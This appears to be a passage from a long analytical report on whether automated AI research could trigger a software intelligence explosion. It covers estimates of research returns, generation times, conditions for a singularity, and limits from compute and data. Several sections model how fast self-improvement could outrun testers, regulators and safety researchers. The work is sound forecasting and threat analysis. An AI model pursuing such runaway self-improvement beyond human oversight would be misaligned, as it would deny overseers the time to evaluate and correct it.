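The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the last, and progress would need 17 doublings and about 32 months to become ten times as fast. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. The estimate of 17 months is therefore probably too short for this value of r.

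Another simplification, starting from today's pace, makes the example too slow. It assumes that millions of AI researchers would achieve no more on their first day than a few thousand people do now. The example shows how the loop behaves but is a poor forecast of dates.

### Estimating r from past research

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared how fast research effort had grown in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with how fast software in each field had improved. They measured effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and improvement by using existing estimates of software progress. The estimates gave only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They then used Bayesian statistics to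 work out which values, from a wide starting range, best fitted the data.

Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are much wider:

- computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09
- reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71
- language models, 1.07 to 3.21

The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, but the other two include values below 1, at which the loop would slow down. Ho and Whitfill consider the separate estimates of λ unrealistic, because there is too little data to distinguish the effects of λ and β, but they hope that the ratio is more reliable.

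They also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers since late 2022. If progress has been steady, r is the growth of software quality divided by the growth of research inputs. In natural logarithms, software quality grew by about 1.1 a year, which is threefold. OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight:

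r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is slightly too low for an explosion. But Ho and Whitfill's figure for software progress is half what Chan and colleagues use for their first doubling. Using the latter's sixfold growth in the same calculation raises r to about 1.6, which is high enough for an explosion, so the result depends on which estimate of past software progress is right.

Neither way of measuring effort is good. People who train large models may publish nothing, and ideas move between fields. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, uses "residual connections", which let information skip a layer. That idea owed much to work on computer vision. Leaving out some of the effort doesn't change the estimate of r if that effort grew at the same rate as the rest, since r depends only on growth. But academic research, which OpenAI often draws on,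 has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own research, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

The growth of compute is likely to have the opposite effect. Developers had more compute every year while making these improvements, some of which work only at large scale. The transformer is far better than older designs when trained with a great deal of compute, but only a little better when trained with less. Chan and colleagues conclude that some gains attributed to software may have depended on extra chips. If so, r would be lower than historical estimates in a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips.

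They also say the true figure could be higher, because most estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later training and better tools around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains all came from such tools.

Nobody can calculate the net effect of these biases, so it helps to look at a field with better records. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published estimates of r and finds central values from about 0.8 to 4. The lowest is for computer chess, at 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. This estimate has better data on progress than the others because researchers can follow chess programs' ratings from year to year. One game is a narrow basis for predicting AI research as a whole, but the chess estimate is a reason for caution about the higher figures.

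These estimates also don't account for whether extra researchers would run short of compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that even a partial dependence on compute would cut their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1 in every case. Whitfill and Wu (2025) reached opposite conclusions about that dependence from two models of the same data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

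### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. In his view, having machines do the research instead of people doesn't remove this difficulty, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

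There is strong evidence for the decline. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rose while its productivity fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. The eighteen-fold fall for computer chips comes from this paper, and The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts it at about 6.8 per cent a year. The fall has been larger in medicine where, according to Thorstad, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

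But r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Between 1971 and 2014, ideas for making chips denser got harder to find, but slowly compared with the progress they brought. Chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, an r of roughly 5.

Progress in chips didn't accelerate explosively, because a chip twice as good didn't double the number of engineers. The figure of 5 also isn't directly comparable with the estimates for AI. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes r higher. Even so, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find doesn't support the view that an automated loop would have to slow down.

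Thorstad's doubts about how long fast growth could last are harder to answer. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model that extended this pattern predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Similarly, a value of r estimated from ten years of data might not hold while software quality rises another 512-fold. For example, the easy improvements might run out after three doublings.

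How much this matters depends on how far self-improvement has to go. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed people as much as people exceed mice. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author defend both the strong version of the hypothesis and a weaker one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. A burst of progress that ended after a year could still leave governments and safety researchers far behind.

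Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

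This depends partly on the choice of scale. Each 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. More importantly, the loop can run without any rise in intelligence. If a model that can already do research becomes half as expensive to run, the company gets twice as many researchers for the same money, however one measures their intelligence. Thorstad's argument is much stronger against a loop that depends on making each researcher more intelligent.

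### Millions of researchers at once

If AI systems become cheaper without becoming smarter, the loop depends on finding useful work for more and more of them. Suppose automation increases a company's researchers from 2,000 to 20 million. With a λ of 0.5, the growth equation predicts that research would immediately go 100 times as fast. With a λ of 1.40, it would go nearly 400,000 times as fast, and the company would make the progress that used to take a year in about 80 seconds.

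The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that existing tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, and some improvements depend on earlier ones. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting them test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents can do the same for AI research.

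The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition on r still determines whether an explosion occurs. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion is delayed but not prevented. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

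Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AIs that do research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with everything the old ones know, without years of education, and can share code and results. But the copies also share blind spots. Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins would have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr made together.

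Readers raised the same problem when Davidson's co-author presented *Rebooting the singularity* online. One objected that two copies of an AI are not like two researchers, who bring different training and ideas. The co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher whom a company can copy. The copies start out alike, but they can retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that the value of a few copies of Ava would grow roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would suffer badly from groupthink.

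They may both be right. The second Ava may be as useful as the first and the millionth almost useless, but an equation with a constant λ can't represent this. Hardly anyone has studied where the benefits run out. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and the same amount of time to work on it, then seeing when extra agents stop helping.

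### What software quality measures

The growth equation also combines several kinds of progress in one number, A. Progress can reduce the compute needed to run a model, reduce the compute needed to train one, or give models new abilities. Only the first kind makes the number of AI researchers rise exactly in proportion to A. But the existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Applying them to the loop requires assuming that a model trained with twice the effective compute does the work of two models trained with the original amount. Chan and colleagues make this assumption and admit that it may be wrong.

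Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when A stands for running efficiency, the equation describes a labour explosion, in which the number of workers soars but none of them becomes more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound on what might happen, since the company could also make its AI systems more intelligent. That is reasonable if the systems can already do every part of the research. If they can't, extra copies may add very little. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would probably have had little effect on the world.

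Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating quantity as a substitute for quality. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other, so each has its own version of r and both must exceed 1.

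To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli starts with how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. Tadepalli combines this rate with three estimates from training and finds that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff grew by 0.86 on the same scale, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07.

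He measures capability by METR's time horizons. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. He attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra compute, which gives an r of 3.45. This value depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. They are mostly self-contained problems with a clear end, so the real r could be much lower.

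Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range that covered the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much of the research.

In the simulation, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of the rate differ by about a factor of ten, and AI companies hold much of the data that could narrow the range.

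## How long each round of improvement takes

Chan and colleagues' growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, so every AI researcher works slightly faster as soon as software gets slightly better. In practice, somebody has to find each improvement, build it into a system, and test and deploy that system before research speeds up. The *generation time*, T, is how long one round takes, from one system to the successor it helped to build. Ord borrowed the term from population biology, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. Epidemiologists use it for the time between one infection and the infections it causes.

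How fast something grows depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it gains per round. A large cod lays millions of eggs a year. A bacterium only splits in two, but it can do so every twenty minutes, so it can have a million descendants in under seven hours. Likewise, AI systems that improved by 10 per cent every month would be about 3.1 times as good after a year, while systems that improved only once a year, by 100 per cent, would be twice as good.

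A doubling time combines how long each round takes with how much it achieves. In Ord's example, one loop doubles ability every second and another quadruples it every two seconds, so both have a doubling time of one second. In Chan and colleagues' faster case, the doubling time of software quality shrinks from 4.5 months to half a month. This could happen because the rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more, and which of these happens greatly affects how the process ends.

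### Machines that design faster machines

One of the first people to put the loop into equations was Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine learning. Ord gives a simple version of his model. Computing speed doubles in two years. The researchers who produce the next doubling are programs running on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, and so on:

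2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left until year four equals the time that doubling took. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, so computing speed passes every finite level before then. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line at year four that it never reaches, called a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, a narrower idea than Vinge's.

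The original model also included money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community (people and machines), x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. If c stayed at 1, the price of computing would halve every four years, but it halves every two years once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones.

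If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after four to five years. With a tenth of the money, this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long because computing keeps getting cheaper. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations no longer applied, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely.

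The simple version becomes unrealistic long before infinity, because its tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time. It also assumes that chips get no harder to improve, but Bloom and colleagues found that they do.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tried to find out how strong the feedback between knowledge and computer speed must be to produce a singularity. In his first model, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete.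 He found that growth is only exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but that speed still becomes infinite at a definite date if it rises with the square of knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact dividing line between growth that becomes infinite in a finite time and growth that doesn't. If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x^p, it becomes infinite at time 1/(p − 1) for any p above 1. That is time 1 if p is 2, time 10 if p is 1.1 and time 100 if p is 1.01. If x instead grows at a rate of x(1 + ln x), it never becomes infinite, though by time 3 it has reached about 190 million, compared with 20 for an ordinary exponential.

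In Solomonoff's loop, this means the total time can be finite even if the machines don't double in speed every time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, which have no finite total. About 12,000 generations still fit into the first twenty years, but there is never a date by which infinitely many have finished.

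### When growth can become infinite

Recent economic models usually reduce the loop to dA/dt = kA^p. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research effort. In Chan and colleagues' notation p = 1 + λ − β, or 1.39 with their central values. Any p above 1 produces a singularity in this equation. Ord shows that the result depends on treating the loop as continuous, and replaces it with separate rounds. Round n takes a time T_n and adds an amount ΔA_n to the system's ability. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if,

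- the generation times T_n add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA_n add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

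Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. The fourth round ends after about two years and one month, when ability is a number with 620 digits. Yet there is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit.

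In Ord's opposite example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. The times add up to about 100.6 years, but the gains have no finite total, so ability becomes infinite at the end of that period. If ability starts at 1, however, it has only just passed 500 after a hundred years, seven months before the singularity. Together, the two examples show that explosive growth need not lead to a singularity, and that a singularity can follow a century in which nothing alarming happens.

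Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds indefinitely. If rounds have a minimum length, however small, ability can't become infinite in a finite time (a singularity), but it can still grow faster than exponentially. Suppose each round takes three months and squares the system's ability, starting from 2. Ability is 4 after one round, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and it passes four billion after fifteen months.

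*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result from the continuous equation. It assumed that improved software takes a fixed time to deploy, so today's research depends on the software of some months ago. Any such delay removes the singularity. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that has become 100 times as good is 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately.

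### From seconds to decades

AI companies run several improvement loops at once, and a round takes far longer in some than in others. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, improving a model's main training takes months, building a new chip factory or data centre takes several years, and inventing a successor to the lithography that prints today's best chips takes decades.

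The fastest loops, which improve a model's tools but not the model itself, probably run out of improvements first. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on one test while the model inside it stayed the same. But if better tools can at most triple what a given model achieves, a thousand edits in one afternoon might achieve all of that gain, and any further progress would require a better model.

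Hardware takes the longest to improve, and each round may be getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that each further tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. On one projection, this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Solomonoff's model, by contrast, requires each round of hardware improvement to be shorter than the last. AI might eventually speed up construction, but a software explosion could happen without that.

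The main training run matters most to how long each round of software improvement takes. Chan and colleagues say this run can take three months or more. According to Epoch AI, training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch expects companies to reach that limit around 2027.

The reason for the limit also bears on an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company has already fixed a model's release date. Starting the training earlier allows more computing time, but commits the company to older methods and chips. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about 4.05-fold together. A run of L years is then worth L × 4.05^(−L), which is highest when

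L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

If software improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give a best training run length of about a month. A month-long run on the same chips does only about an eighth as much computation, so better methods would have to make up the difference.

Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training, for example with more reinforcement learning, instead of starting again from random weights. Chan and colleagues mention this and more efficient training as possible ways around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

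Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent software progress from accelerating. If each round makes training twice as efficient, a company can use part of that gain to train a better model and part to shorten the run. With an even split, each run takes about 71 per cent as long as the last. If the first run took 100 days, all the later runs together would take less than a year, provided the doublings continued.

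Retraining would still delay the intelligence explosion considerably. In Davidson's simulations, if the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes roughly twice as long as it would without retraining, or more than seven months.

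Training runs can't get shorter forever. The updates in a run have to happen one after another, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. If a run needs 300,000 updates and each takes a tenth of a second, it lasts more than eight hours, however many chips the developer owns. Developers can reduce the number of updates or speed them up, but only to a point, and they still need time to design each run and check the result.

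### From human pace to machine pace

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases, because there is a minimum generation time. At first people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential at a machine pace. Finally, progress slows to a plateau as the systems approach some limit, which might be the best that neural networks can do or the most they can learn from the available data. Either limit could be well below what physics allows.

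Suppose each round of improvement makes software 50 per cent better. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, but no round can take less than a month. After 17 rounds and 50 months, software is almost 1,000 times as good as at the start, and each further round takes about a month. Software then improves about 130-fold a year, compared with about 2.3-fold in the first year. After 60 months, it is about 57,000 times as good as at the start. Without the one-month minimum, it would have become infinitely good by then.

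The steady exponential phase depends on Ord's assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, the gains shrink and progress slows, even though the rounds stay short. If better systems make larger percentage gains in each round, growth remains faster than exponential, as in Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay. The speed of progress therefore depends on the returns to research effort as well as the length of each round.

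### An uncertain date and a late warning

Even if an explosion were certain, its date could be hard to predict. Li and colleagues studied this with a random version of Chan and colleagues' equation that leaves out the deployment delay. In their version, improvements arrive one at a time after waits of random length, and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. The average wait gets shorter as software improves. An explosion still happens if r is above 1 and never otherwise, but its date, when software quality becomes infinite, now varies.

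Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly how fast that rate would rise in an explosion.

| Each improvement multiplies software quality by | Average time to explosion, in months | Range covering 90% of cases | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average months left by then |
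|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

The arrival date of superintelligence is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small improvements, because random variation in the waits between them largely cancels out. A warning can then come early. With only a few large improvements, a single slow or lucky discovery can move the date by months. Random variation can also hide early acceleration. If every improvement doubles software quality, the average wait falls by 24 per cent each time, but an individual wait may easily be twice or half the average.

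The forecast's uncertainty stays the same relative to the time remaining, even as the explosion gets closer, because after each improvement the same process starts again at a faster speed. If each improvement doubles software quality, the time remaining is 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with 90 per cent of cases between 2.1 and 7.1 times. If doublings now take a month on average, the explosion is probably between two and seven months away.

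To have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' example starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would have less than a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time.

Uncertainty about r further widens the range of possible dates. Li and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimated range for computer vision, keeping only values of r above 1. In half of these cases, the explosion came within about 17 months, but in 15 per cent it took more than five years and in 7 per cent more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long delays.

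These figures aren't forecasts of AI development, because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is, or even what should count as one, and the model leaves out shortages of compute and data. The result about detection is probably the most useful, because real observers have less information than the one in the model. They see papers, products and test scores, and have to estimate the rates that Li and colleagues gave their observer.

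Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will become singular, because that depends on how the loop behaves later. For example, if monthly growth starts at 10 per cent and rises by 10 points each month, AI improves about 310-fold in a year, but the improvement never becomes infinite. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training and reinforcement learning, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

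### Fast without a singularity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable, so ruling out a singularity is not very reassuring. He points out that AI could make research ten times as fast and then not speed it up any further. Progress would follow the same curve as before, but each year would bring a decade's worth. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force. In that time, AI would make more than thirty years' worth of progress.

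Solomonoff had a similar worry in 1985. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. He wrote that people had not done very well at deciding how to use nuclear energy, even with decades to do so.

A minimum generation time of a month would make a singularity impossible but still allow twelve new generations of AI a year. If testers needed six months to find out how one generation behaved, a company could have built six more by the time they finished.

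## What could hold the process back

A company with millions of automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Chan and colleagues' growth equation leaves this out, because its only input is research labour. If the company can't run enough experiments, extra researchers add little, and self-improvement could stall however short the rounds become. The company could also run out of useful data, or find that a few essential tasks still need people. Even if its software kept improving, the rest of the world might take decades to put it to use.

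### Too many researchers for the chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. A high σ would mean that good researchers can make do with fewer experiments, perhaps by designing them better or trying ideas on small models first. A σ of zero would mean that every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

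Whitfill and Wu combine research compute, K, and research labour, L, into one measure of research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of each input, so its research effort is 1. It then adds researchers but no chips.

| Researchers multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
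|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, makes hardly any difference to how much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles, but it almost entirely determines the speedup after a thousandfold increase, which automation might bring. A company therefore can't learn much about an intelligence explosion from an ordinary round of hiring.

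Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation of the growth equation, where λ is how well research labour scales and β is how fast ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must exceed β. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, r has to be above 3.
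- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without help from AI.

A σ below 1 is not very reassuring by itself, because it still allows a burst of progress as research effort rises to a ceiling. With γ at 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting level if σ is 0.5, 16 times if σ is 0.8 and 512 times if σ is 0.9.

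### Two answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the compute behind each company's models. As compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used far more of it per employee. Use rose more than proportionally to the fall in price, and their estimate of σ was 2.58. If that is right, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

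As leading models grow, experiments on small ones may reveal less about them, so researchers may need experiments close to full size. Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ under this assumption, replacing research compute with the number of full-size training runs it could support, and got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

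An invented example shows how the same records can support either the view that compute is a good substitute for researchers or the view that it isn't. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, the price of compute halves, and a company ends up using ten times as much compute per researcher. Compute looks like an excellent substitute, because its use rose tenfold when its price only halved. But suppose the company's leading models have also grown tenfold. A full-size experiment now needs ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much, yet the company still runs as many per researcher as before. It would do that only if it had no substitute for those experiments.

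Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The error matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed much, the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong.

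The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute another way. Taking the size of leading models into account also changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve the extrapolation. If AIs were much better at this than people, they could make more progress with the same number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.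 But even accurate answers about doubling would be weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Compute could also limit progress if better methods work well only in large training runs. By one widely used estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this improvement by putting older components back into a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates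 for changes they couldn't test still left the total improvement below 100-fold.

Scale seems to account for most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. In 2022, developers corrected how they divided compute between bigger models and more text, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

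A company with a fixed stock of chips could not rely on repeating gains like these. It might even miss the best ideas, because a method that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test. But the large factors are extrapolated from experiments whose biggest model had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and a small error in the slope of the trend would change the result a great deal. The study also covers only the period up to 2023, before reasoning models.

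Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025, and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute to match the result. At the 2025 scale, the new methods would have given only a 2.5-fold gain. This difference would lower r by about a quarter, enough to bring an estimate of 1.2 below 1, but not one of 1.4. Davidson guesses that companies actually compare their methods every few months, and compute grows less in that time, so the correction should be smaller. Estimates of r that draw on many years of data need a larger correction.

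Recent statements from Anthropic also suggest that scale matters less than it did. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

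Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company needs compute for the experiments that lead to a model's methods, as well as for the run that produces the finished model. Anthropic's figures therefore weaken Gundlach and colleagues' worry about large training runs more than their worry about too few experiments.

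### Running out of text

Developers get the most from their compute if they enlarge a model and its training text in equal proportion, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, which increases the need for text about 2.2-fold a year, far faster than the supply of human writing grows. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. A company that kept its training compute fixed would avoid this growing need for text. But if its models surpassed human experts, those experts might struggle to write useful demonstrations for them.

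Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent progress in methods came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of it did, and others who think that better methods mainly let developers get more out of the same data. This matters because some improvements in data can happen only once. For example, a developer that has filtered the rubbish out of its training text can't gain much by filtering it again.

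Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks offers a way around the shortage. A proof checker can check a proof's validity within seconds or minutes, and a set of tests can do much the same for a program. A model can therefore learn from millions of its own attempts, which people don't have to write. This helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming.

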